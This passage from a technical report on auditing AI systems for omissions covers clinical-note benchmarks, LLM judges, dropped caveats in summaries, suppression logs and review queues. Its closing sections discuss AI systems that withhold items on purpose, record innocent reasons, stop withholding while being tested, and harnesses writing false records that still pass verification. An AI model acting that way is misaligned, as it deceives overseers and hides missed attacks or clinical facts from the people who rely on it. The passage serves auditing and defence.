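The researchers built the key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three more model reviews checked that the facts were supported, mattered clinically and did not come from outside the transcript. To test this step, the researchers used 30 consultations and fact lists they had written themselves. In the 27 consultations where the model's list passed review, the model recovered 646 of the researchers' 650 facts.

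A model then used each list to repair the clinician's note, producing a clean version. The researchers made a flawed copy of each clean note by removing, adding or altering one fact. The final set has 500 pairs from 117 consultations, with 298 omissions and 202 additions or alterations. However, 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.

Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information, and about 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed verification by the models that checked the edits. The researchers therefore also made pairs in which a fragment or full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

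Each fact also needed a severity grade. When two generations of the same model family graded without written definitions, one called 52 facts "supporting", and the other called 37 of those "critical". The researchers then wrote the rubric that, as described earlier, accompanied a rise in agreement from a kappa of 0.18 to 0.66. Graders apply it in order:

1. If the error would plausibly lead a clinician to act differently, it is critical.
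2. If it removes a safeguard or creates a hidden risk, as a missing drug allergy does, it is also critical.
3. If it only makes the note a weaker record, it is supporting.
4. Anything else is peripheral. A grader who is torn between two grades picks the lower one.

The graders and the facts had also changed, so the rubric may not explain all of the increase in agreement. But agreement was still 0.50 to 0.56 when the researchers used the rubric in the original, harder comparison, which suggests that the rubric accounts for most of the increase.

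Grades can agree and still be wrong. The rubric made one model family grade more severely, raising the share of facts it called critical from 51% to 64%. The best outside check is small. A clinician with no other role in the study graded 12 findings from the researchers' companion audit of AI scribes, matching the rubric-based grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

### How eight judges performed

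The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge checked either only for support in the transcript or for both support and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined.

The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

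In practice, a judge has to assess each note on its own, without a clean copy to compare it with. Judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. Among the designs that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Rewording the judge's instructions made little difference. The company's own product prompt tells the judge not to flag omissions. Deleting that line did not improve detection, which went from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% for all three versions, so telling it to report omissions did improve the judge, but not enough to make it reliable.

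The results depend partly on which model is the judge and how much it can reason. The main tests used one model family with reasoning switched off, to reflect the cost limits of routine monitoring. With a large reasoning budget, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from the Gemini family, which could not run without reasoning, caught 19–21% of omissions at false-alarm rates of 0.9–3.6% with an ordinary completeness prompt. Judges can therefore detect some omissions at a usable rate. The Gemini judge still scored lower on omissions (0.68) than on added or altered content (0.96).

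People may not share this weakness. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The list-then-check procedure

The most effective remedy was to ask about specific facts. An auditor can use the same procedure for any text with a source:

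1. **List the facts in the source without looking at the output.** Someone who has read the summary may list what it contains and overlook the same things it does. Each entry should state one fact and quote the passage that supports it. The study's system listed about 39 facts per consultation.
2. **Grade each fact with a written rubric.** This is also the time to remove duplicates and anything the source does not support. Grading has to come before checking, so that the result does not influence the grade.
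3. **Check each fact against the output.** The verdict is present, partly present or absent. Any fact marked absent gets a second look, because the output may express it in different words.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** The study's rule was to flag a note if any critical fact was absent.

Grading the facts matters because even a good note leaves out many of them. A cruder system in the study, which checked about 62 ungraded facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

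The decision rule matters as much. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same verdicts, a threshold on average coverage, the share of listed facts that a note includes, caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. With 38 facts on the list, one omission lowers coverage by only 2.6 percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. The researchers devised the critical-fact rule after seeing the verdicts, which could have inflated its result, but it caught 27.8% of the omissions that they had not used to design it.

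Judging each fact separately helps more than just giving the judge a list of facts. On the held-out pairs, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.57 on omissions. Adding the list of facts to its prompt raised this to 0.63, and also giving it a large reasoning budget raised it to 0.70. A system that gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

The researchers also found a way to do this in a single model call. They used an automatic optimiser, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The resulting prompt tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt was nearly useless with reasoning switched off, but when the judge had a large reasoning budget, it gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10. The researchers therefore flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

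The table compares both methods with three of the eight ordinary designs on the 495 pairs in the main evaluation:

| Method | Score on added or altered content | Score on omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, 0–10 score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
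| List-then-check pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List-then-check in a single call | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods did better on omissions graded critical, with the pipeline catching 39.7% and the single call 58.9%. But each missed most omissions overall, so a note that passes may still lack something important.

The two detection rates do not show which method is better, because the false-alarm rates differ and neither method can be adjusted in small steps. Making the single call stricter by one point cuts its detection rate to 14.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Extending the pipeline's rule to supporting facts raises its detection rate to 59.0%, but it then flags 35.7% of clean notes.

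The choice depends more on how a clinician will check a flagged note. The pipeline gives the missing fact and a quote from the transcript, so the clinician can check one line. The single call gives only a score, so the clinician has to reread the note against the transcript. The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, and one run of the single call costs about $0.05. The pipeline also needs a separate check for fabrication, because an invented sentence does not make any listed fact missing from the note. Its advantage in catching omissions shrinks with a stronger judge model. With Gemini, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions and an ordinary completeness judge caught 16.5%.

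Real notes are harder to audit than constructed ones. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from the AI scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had confirmed no error. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit's review standard was strict. After the researchers reset the single call's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of those with no confirmed error. They did not reset the pipeline's rule, so it has no setting shown to keep false alarms low on real notes. Its flags were still informative, since it identified the omitted fact in 34 of the 45 flagged notes that had a confirmed omission, according to an automatic comparison of the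 wording.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods fail when a note drops a fact from its main place but restates it somewhere else. The evaluation included 57 such pairs. The pipeline caught none and the single call caught four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce by chance.

The cause is the question in step 3. For example, a note might no longer record a painful abdomen under "Examination" but still cite the pain under "Assessment" as a reason for suspecting gallstones. A check for whether the note mentions the pain will correctly find that it does. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading.

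It is debatable whether these are omissions. Someone who reads the whole note will find the fact, but a colleague who reads only the examination findings will miss it. Excluding the 57 pairs raises detection from 24.6% to 30.5% for the pipeline and from 36.9% to 44.1% for the single call. An auditor who wants to count them can record where each fact belongs and check only that section for it. The researchers suggest this approach but have not tested it.

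### Does the test favour the method?

The pipeline closely resembles the process that built the benchmark. Both list facts from the transcript and look for them in the note, and both use the same model to list the facts. The pipeline might therefore do well because both count the same kinds of statements as facts.

The researchers offer three replies. First, the cruder system mentioned above used different prompts and a different model to extract its facts, yet its coverage score on omissions matched that of the pipeline's best run, at 0.80 on the held-out pairs. Second, the extraction step recovered nearly all the facts that people had written down independently. Third, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time.

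These replies make it unlikely that the pipeline won because of shared prompts or a shared model, but they do not show whether clinicians would consider the missing facts documentation failures. The cruder system also works from a list, so it relies on the same definition of an omission, and the physician was one of the paper's authors. The same physician later graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule and at first called only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician raised that to six and considered all ten clinically important. No outside clinician has labelled the benchmark's omissions, which the researchers name as its main unresolved weakness.

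The 34 matches on real notes are useful because nobody planted those omissions. But a panel of models had confirmed the omissions, so the matches are not a fully independent test.

### Summaries that drop the limits on a finding

The same approach can find dropped caveats, which are common in summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts: 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

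- made a claim about a whole group without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- described a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people in the study;
- recommended an action.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did, under a plain request for a summary and under one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

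| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude, and roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the study. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this. They recommend Claude for this work because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries had broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts.

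Human experts did better than the models. The journal service *NEJM Journal Watch* had published summaries of the same 100 medical articles, written by specialists for other specialists, and the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Press office writers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done less well against the models.

One of the trials found that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at two specific doses and with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the doses, the duration, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also added the word "safe", which had no basis in the conclusion it was summarising. Checking the summary against a list of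 caveats would not reveal that addition, which is another reason to check for fabrication separately.

The study's measure is only a rough guide to dropped caveats. It counts a change from "did not increase" to "does not increase", which may matter little, but it does not count a missing side effect unless the conclusion also becomes broader. The study's models also date from 2025 or earlier. To learn which caveats a current system drops, an auditor has to list the caveats in the source and check the output for each one.

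### Checking caveats one by one

For caveats, the list in step 1 should cover four things:

- **Scope:** who or what was studied, at what dose, for how long, and compared with what.
- **Uncertainty:** margins of error, conflicting results, and words such as "may" or "suspected".
- **Side effects:** what they were, how often they occurred, and how often they occurred without the treatment.
- **Warnings:** who should not use the treatment, and what to do before or during its use.

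The list has to keep the uncertainty in each fact. In one consultation from the clinical-note study, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", meaning a bruise, but the written note gave it as a definite diagnosis. The check can catch this change if the list entry is "possible contusion", but an entry of "contusion" would simply match the note. Clinicians also drop uncertainty when they write notes themselves, and this accounted for 163 of the 1,733 discrepancies in their notes.

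Each caveat should also be linked to the claim it limits. A missing side-effect warning may be critical in a summary that recommends a drug, but a summary that never mentions the drug doesn't need one. Without this link, the check would penalise short summaries for leaving out caveats to claims they never made.

Checking disclaimers in a chatbot's answers requires a different list, because the chatbot often has no source document. The auditor can write down which warnings each kind of question requires, such as when chest pain calls for an ambulance, and ask every new version of the model the same questions. The list should name specific warnings, because a general reminder to consult a doctor is easy to add to every answer, and someone with chest pain could read it without learning how urgent the problem is.

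### A worked example

Suppose a family doctor wants a short summary to help decide whether to prescribe a new drug. The source, invented for this example, reads:

> In a 12-week trial, 240 adults with chronic migraine received either the drug or a placebo, 120 in each group. Patients on the drug had two fewer migraine days a month than those on the placebo. The trial excluded people with liver disease. Nine patients on the drug and one on the placebo developed raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage. Doctors should test liver function before starting treatment. Whether the benefit lasts beyond 12 weeks is unknown.

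The AI-written summary reads:

> The drug gives adults with chronic migraine two fewer migraine days a month. Some patients developed raised liver enzymes.

The auditor lists and grades the facts before reading the summary, and then checks each one:

| Fact from the source | Grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced migraine by two days a month compared with a placebo | Critical | Partly present: no mention of the placebo |
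| The patients were adults with chronic migraine | Supporting | Present |
| The trial excluded people with liver disease | Critical | Absent |
| Raised liver enzymes occurred in 9 of 120 patients on the drug and 1 of 120 on the placebo | Critical | Partly present: no numbers or comparison |
| Doctors should test liver function before treatment | Critical | Absent |
| Nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond 12 weeks | Supporting | Absent |

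A judge that checks only whether the source supports each claim would probably pass this summary, but the critical-fact rule flags it for omitting the exclusion and the liver test.

The auditor should set a rule for partly present verdicts before checking. "Some patients" could mean one in a hundred or one in two, and it omits that the problem was nine times as common on the drug. If the auditor counts a critical fact without its numbers as absent, the summary would fail even if it mentioned the exclusion and the test. Otherwise, a system could pass by mentioning every risk vaguely.

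## Keeping suppression logs and reviewable queues

An auditor can sample what a filter excluded only if someone kept it, so a security filter that deletes the alerts it dismisses leaves nothing to sample. If the filter keeps the alerts but not the reasons, the auditor can count the misses but cannot tell which part of the system caused them. An organisation therefore needs a suppression log, which records each withheld item along with the reason and the component that withheld it. It also needs a reviewable queue, which holds those items so that a person can inspect and release them.

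### What to record about each item

The table shows a log entry for one dismissed security alert, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | No. 31,207, with a link to the stored alert | To draw a sample and read the original |
| Time | Received 14:02:10, suppressed 14:02:13 | To find related items and match other records |
| Component and version | Triage model 4.1, prompt 12 | To know what to repair, and which other items it handled |
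| Score | 0.46 | To separate close calls from clear dismissals |
| Threshold | 0.50 | To judge the score by the setting in force at the time |
| Reason | Dismissed by the model alone | To count suppressions by cause |
| Seen by a person | No | To separate confirmed dismissals from unseen ones |

A score means little without the threshold that applied when it was logged. If the team later lowers the threshold to 0.40, an old entry with a score of 0.46 will look like an alert that should have passed. The recorded version has to cover the prompt as well as the model, because a change in the prompt's wording can shift the filter's operating point.

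Each reason for suppression should be recorded as a code from a short list, so that people can count how often each reason occurs. If the model also writes an explanation, the log should keep it separately, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what determined its verdict. A code doesn't establish motive either, because a model that withholds an alert on purpose leaves the same entry as one that misjudges it. When two components would each have suppressed the item, the entry should name both, because fixing only one would not release the item.

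The last field should distinguish "opened" from "reviewed", since someone may have opened the alert without deciding anything. The log should also record the reviewer's name, decision and time.

### Why the model should not write the log

An intact log can still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the records written by harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and carry out their tool calls. They gave one harness a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it so that later edits can be detected. They then made the harness write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed verification, because the chain detects only changes made after the harness writes a record.

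Records can also lose content without anyone tampering with them. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the resulting records looked complete. Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. Comparing this ledger with the harness's records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On another set of records, people without a ledger noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean records.

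Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a simple model of an audit to prove that no signature or hash chain can establish that records are complete if only the audited party writes them. That party could have left something out and produced the same records. An auditor therefore needs a second writer that the audited party doesn't control.

The program that receives items for a filter can number each one before passing it to the model, and the program that delivers items to people can record what it delivered. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for monitoring AI agents, uses numbering in this way so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. The numbers have to be assigned before filtering, because if the filter numbers only the items it logs, an omitted item leaves no gap.

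### Reconciling the counts

With separate records of what came in and what went out, an auditor can check whether the suppression log is complete. Suppose the intake program received 50,000 alerts, the delivery program showed 1,000 to analysts, and the log contains 48,960 suppressed alerts:

50,000 − 1,000 − 48,960 = 40 unaccounted for

In the earlier example, the auditor found no attacks in a sample of 3,000 suppressed alerts, which meant at most about 49 misses and a recall of at least 89%. If the auditor drew that sample from this log, the 40 alerts missing from the log could not have been selected. If all 40 were attacks, there could be about 89 misses, and the guaranteed recall would fall to 82%.

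The intake numbers show which alerts are missing, and what those alerts have in common may explain why. If they all arrived within the same minute, the filter may have crashed. If they are all unusually long, the model may have failed to process them. Some may still have been waiting for a decision when the count took place.

The auditor has to match item numbers, not just totals, because the totals would still agree if the filter had lost 40 alerts and logged another 40 twice. The matching has to run in both directions, to look for alerts that came in but have no outcome and for log entries with no corresponding alert. This check covers only what reached the intake program, so it cannot reveal an alert that an earlier filter dropped.

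### Suppression records in two security products

Vendors' documentation shows how they designed such records, but it is not evidence of how well their filters perform. Smikar's *Exporting the Suppression Journal for Audit* describes a journal in Burrow, a product that emails security alerts to its users. Whenever Burrow does not send an email about an alert, it records the time, user, category, severity, and one of ten reason codes. Most codes refer to ordinary rules, such as a one-hour pause after a similar email, but `llm_dismissed` means that the AI triage step classified the alert as not real.

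Separating the model's dismissals from the others lets an auditor sample them directly. Smikar suggests filtering by this code to find alerts that Burrow suppressed on the AI verdict alone, without human review. But the code only identifies the component that dismissed the alert and doesn't show whether someone later opened it. The published fields also don't include an item number, model version, score or threshold, so an auditor would have to match entries to alerts by time, user and category, and could not tell which dismissals were close calls.

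Access is limited too. The dashboard's activity feed covers only the last 48 hours, so an alert suppressed on Friday evening no longer appears there on Monday morning. The alert stays in a separate history, flagged as not real, but getting a full extract of the journal requires a support ticket.

*Journey to AlertZero*, from the security software company Elastic, describes a system in which a model classifies each alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive, and attaches a note with its confidence and rationale. The system can also close alerts automatically, though this is off by default. Customers who turn it on set a confidence threshold, and the system closes only alerts that it classifies as false positives above that threshold. Elastic advises customers to start with notes alone, compare them with their analysts' decisions, and then enable closing for one detection rule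 at a time. It also advises them to monitor "true-positive escapes", or real attacks that the system closed, more closely than how much the queue shrinks.

This design is cautious, but the threshold applies to the model's own confidence, so the alert for a real attack will still be closed if the model confidently mistakes it for a false positive. To find out how often this happens, the customer has to review a sample of the closed alerts.

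Elastic, describing its own security team, reports that the share of correct verdicts from a similar system rose from 60% to 92% after its agents received more context. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. Like any accuracy figure, this one does not show how many attacks the system would miss.

### The EU's database of content restrictions

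The largest public log of this kind is the Digital Services Act (DSA) Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since 25 September 2023. Under the DSA, online platforms that remove, demote or otherwise restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms must explain each decision in a "statement of reasons" and send a version without personal data to the database. This duty does not apply when a platform ranks a lawful post so low that hardly anyone sees it but does not treat it as a violation.

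The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counts statements from the past 180 days. One snapshot shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The total changes as the 180-day window moves, and *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports more than 4.7 billion on 16 November 2026.

The platforms write the entries themselves. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. It found widespread inconsistencies within the data and between the data and the platforms' own transparency reports.

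In July 2025 the Commission introduced a common format for those reports, with categories that match the database, which made the two easier to reconcile. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports with 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. X filed no statements on 52 days, and TikTok filed none on 36. X's median delay between a decision and its statement was 30.9 days, although the law requires platforms to file without undue delay.

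Many of the counts did not match either. The table compares actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
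| YouTube, other content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Platforms may have labelled the same action differently in the two sources, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Snapchat's 0.69 million statements were 28.2% of everything it filed, so it filed about 2.4 million in total. Its report lists over 17 million more actions than that. The two sources may also count some actions differently, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the gap this explains.

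Even a close match, such as Facebook's, does not prove that the records are complete, because the platform wrote both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that self-reporting lets platforms disclose information selectively and comply formally while giving little detail.

The reports also contain the platforms' own estimates of how well their automated moderation works. For content other than advertisements, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and 52% recall. YouTube's recall figure is so low that it may be a reporting error or be based on an unusual definition.

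Even complete counts would not ensure that the reasons given are useful. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms, had a language model code them, and checked the results. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule that the platform cited, though the database has a field for it. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Another explained that its team did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement. The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day, so it does not show how common these faults are. But a check that every field contains text would have passed all of them, so someone has to read a sample of the entries to find out whether the reasons are meaningful.

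### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, will also require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. These logs are not designed to reveal omissions. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

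These duties do not apply yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), the rules for the uses listed in Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as biometric identification and hiring.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.
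- 2 August 2030 at the latest for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use before the rules applied.

Other high-risk systems on the market or in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, as Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* and BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* summarise.

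Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. The log must cover when the system was in use, which database it searched, who verified the results, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". It does not have to include the input data from searches that found nothing. If a system fails to recognise a missing child whose picture is in the database, the minimum log will not contain the image it failed to match. An organisation that wants to measure misses has to log those images too. BAUER GROUP's guide describes the required input data as data "that led to a search", which would include failed searches, but the law is narrower.

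### Designing the review queue

A queue needs a default for items that nobody reviews in time. It can either hold them, which keeps them suppressed, or release them to the people who use the filter's output. Holding suits a spam filter, because releasing every unreviewed message would undo its work. Releasing is better when one miss could do more harm than many needless checks, as with a possible break-in to a hospital's network. The same queue can use both defaults, for example by releasing severe alerts that scored near the threshold and holding the rest.

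An item that times out should leave the queue marked "expired without review", because "dismissed" would suggest someone had looked at it. Standing rules that suppress a whole category also need an expiry date. *Triage Your AI Findings*, the documentation for a security product from Mend, shows why. When a user suppresses an AI component, the product hides both existing findings about it and those from later scans, leaving them out of default reports and dashboards. A user who accepts a small risk in August could therefore hide a serious flaw that a scan finds in October. The product logs each suppression and lets users reverse it, but someone has to remember to look. An expiry date would bring the decision back for review, as would a rule that reopens it when a more severe finding appears.

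Releasing an item should be easier than suppressing a category. If a reviewer wrongly releases an alert, a colleague does one needless check, so any reviewer should be able to release an alert alone. A standing rule can hide thousands of items, so it needs a named owner and a stated reason. Mend's product allows only administrators and security analysts to suppress findings, and prompts them to choose a reason. They have to add a comment only if the reason is "Ignore".

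Some cases need a reviewer from outside the organisation. The DSA lets users take platforms' decisions to independent dispute bodies. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Users choose which decisions to contest, so this figure is not the platforms' overall error rate.

The reviewers' decisions should also reach the people who maintain the filter. Elastic's triage agents read how analysts closed cases under the same detection rule over the previous 30 days, including their written reasons. This history can help correct repeated false alarms, but it helps correct misses only if someone reviews dismissed alerts. If a filter closes every example of a new attack without review, the history contains no evidence of the mistake. The queue should therefore include a random sample of clear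 dismissals as well as the close calls.

### When reviewers cannot check everything

Suppose a filter suppresses 2,000 items a day, and the team can review 100. At five minutes each, that is about a day's work for one person, while reviewing all 2,000 would take 20 people. Of the 2,000 items, 200 scored near the threshold and 1,800 did not. The team draws a random sample from each group:

| | Near the threshold | Elsewhere |
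|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 200 | 1,800 |
| Reviewed | 70 | 30 |
| Real items found | 7 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | about 20 | 0 |
| Upper limit on misses (95%) | about 36 | 171 |

Near the threshold, 10% of the reviewed items were real, which suggests about 20 misses among the 200. The team has found and released seven, so about 13 remain among the other 130 items. Releasing those 130 by default would give analysts roughly ten items for each real one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a miss would be.

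The team found no real items in its sample of 30 from the other group, but the sample is too small to rule them out. By the sampling bound for an empty sample, up to 9.5% of the group, or 171 items, could be real. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in this group.

Moving 40 reviews from the first group to the second would lower that limit from 171 to about 75, but the team would then find about three real items a day instead of seven. The team can avoid this choice by combining results over time. After 30 similar days with no finds in the second group, it will have reviewed 900 items there, and the limit will fall to about 6 misses a day. One find among the 900 would raise the limit to about 9.5.

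The pooled figure limits only the average number of misses over the month. If the filter missed 171 items in this group on a single day, that day's sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. Severe items may therefore need a larger daily sample.

Pooling reviews also becomes harder when the team uses them to correct the filter. If the team changes the filter halfway through the month, the reviews from the first 15 days describe the old filter. The remaining 450 reviews support an upper limit of about 12 misses a day instead of 6. The team can reduce this problem by saving its corrections and changing the filter once a month, unless a miss is too serious to wait. The version field in the log shows which days the team can combine.

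### How logs and queues fail

The pooled result has a serious weakness because the recorded answer for every item in the second group was "dismiss" for 30 days. A reviewer who had stopped reading and clicked "dismiss" each time would have produced the same 900 entries.

The team can tell the two apart by planting items it knows to be real and counting how many the reviewers release. If they release 40 of 50, they recognise about 80%, and the limit of 6 misses a day rises to 7.5. If they release none, the 900 dismissals are worthless as evidence. The planted items have to be as subtle as the attacks the filter is likely to miss.

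The design of the screen can encourage the habit. Elastic has added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it with one click. This saves time when the verdict is right, but it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Elastic also instructs the triage agents to treat the analyst's chosen reason as the truth. If analysts clicked the button without checking, measured agreement would rise and the agents would treat their own mistakes as correct. A team can limit this by hiding the model's verdict from reviewers for a random share of cases and comparing the results.

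People may also stop reading the records. Elastic's analysts ignored the system's early case summaries, which were long and were wrong about 40% of the time. People are even less likely to read a suppression log with tens of thousands of entries a day. Instead, a team can have a named person check a few daily counts: items unaccounted for, items that expired without review, and real items found in the samples. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to open the log.

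A complete log also creates a privacy risk. Most suppressed security alerts concern people who did nothing wrong, and a searchable history of those alerts is a record of employees' behaviour. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Sixteen said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Staff who distrust a log may adjust what goes into it, which makes it less useful to an auditor.

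Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the audit needs, with limits on access and retention. For a suppression log, this could mean storing a link to each item instead of a copy and restricting who can open it. The team could delete the items once it has drawn and reviewed its samples, and keep the scores and reasons for longer. Once an item is gone, nobody can check whether dismissing it was right, so the team has to keep items long enough for a missed attack or a complaint to come to light.

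Even a carefully kept suppression log misses some omissions. In one simulated consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician asked about allergies while prescribing a drug and the patient answered, but the AI scribe's note did not mention allergies. The scribe never handled the patient's answer as a separate item, so it had nothing to log as suppressed. Checking that each conversation produced a note would not reveal the omission either. Someone has to compare the note with the conversation, which is possible only if the clinic keeps the recording or transcript, the most sensitive record it has of the visit.

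## What each method catches when a system may be withholding on purpose

An organisation can compare a filter's recall with another system's at the same precision, log every item the filter suppresses, or queue suppressed items for people to review. The table shows what each method catches and misses.

| | Recall test at matched precision | Suppression log | Reviewable queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it detects | A system that finds fewer relevant test items than its rival at the same precision | Which items the filter withheld, and which component withheld them | Individual misses, in time to release them |
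| What it costs | Labels for the test items, renewed as the incoming items change | Storage, a second record of what came in, and a risk to privacy | Reviewers' time every day |
| Whom the auditor must trust | The people who wrote the answer key | The people who run the intake and delivery programs | The reviewers, and whoever decides which items they see |
| Accidental omissions it misses | Kinds of item that the test set lacks | Misses whose log entries look ordinary | Items that nobody reviews or that reviewers wrongly dismiss |
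| Deliberate omissions it misses | Withholding that stops during tests | Withholding logged under an innocent reason | Withheld items whose scores keep them away from reviewers |

### Accidental omissions

The methods work well together when omissions are accidental, because the fault is the same whether or not anyone is checking. In the earlier stream of 50,000 alerts, the filter suppresses 49,000. Suppose a software update makes it dismiss all 200 alerts written in Portuguese, five of which come from attacks. A recall test that uses only English alerts would show no change. A random review of 600 suppressed alerts would include two or three of the Portuguese ones, and probably none of the five attacks.

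The log would help if the team counted its entries by language. The filter normally suppresses 98% of alerts, so about four of the 200 should have reached analysts, but none did. That would happen by chance a little under 2% of the time, which is a reason to look further but not proof of a fault. At five minutes per alert, one person could review all 200 in about two days and find the attacks. The team could then add Portuguese alerts to the recall test to check that its repair worked.

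### When random sampling still works

A system that withholds on purpose may behave differently when tested and may log innocent reasons for what it hides. Random sampling of the excluded items can still work because it does not rely on the system's behaviour during a test or on its explanations.

The guarantee described earlier does not depend on which suppressed items are relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat the relevant items as fixed, so the only randomness is in the auditor's draw. If the pool contains 244 real alerts, a random sample of 600 is equally likely to include at least one of them whether the filter missed them by accident or hid them on purpose. This holds only if the audit meets three conditions.

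The auditor has to draw the sample after the system has made its decisions, using random numbers the system could not predict. If the system supplied the sample, or could tell in advance which alerts the auditor would check, the result would describe only those alerts.

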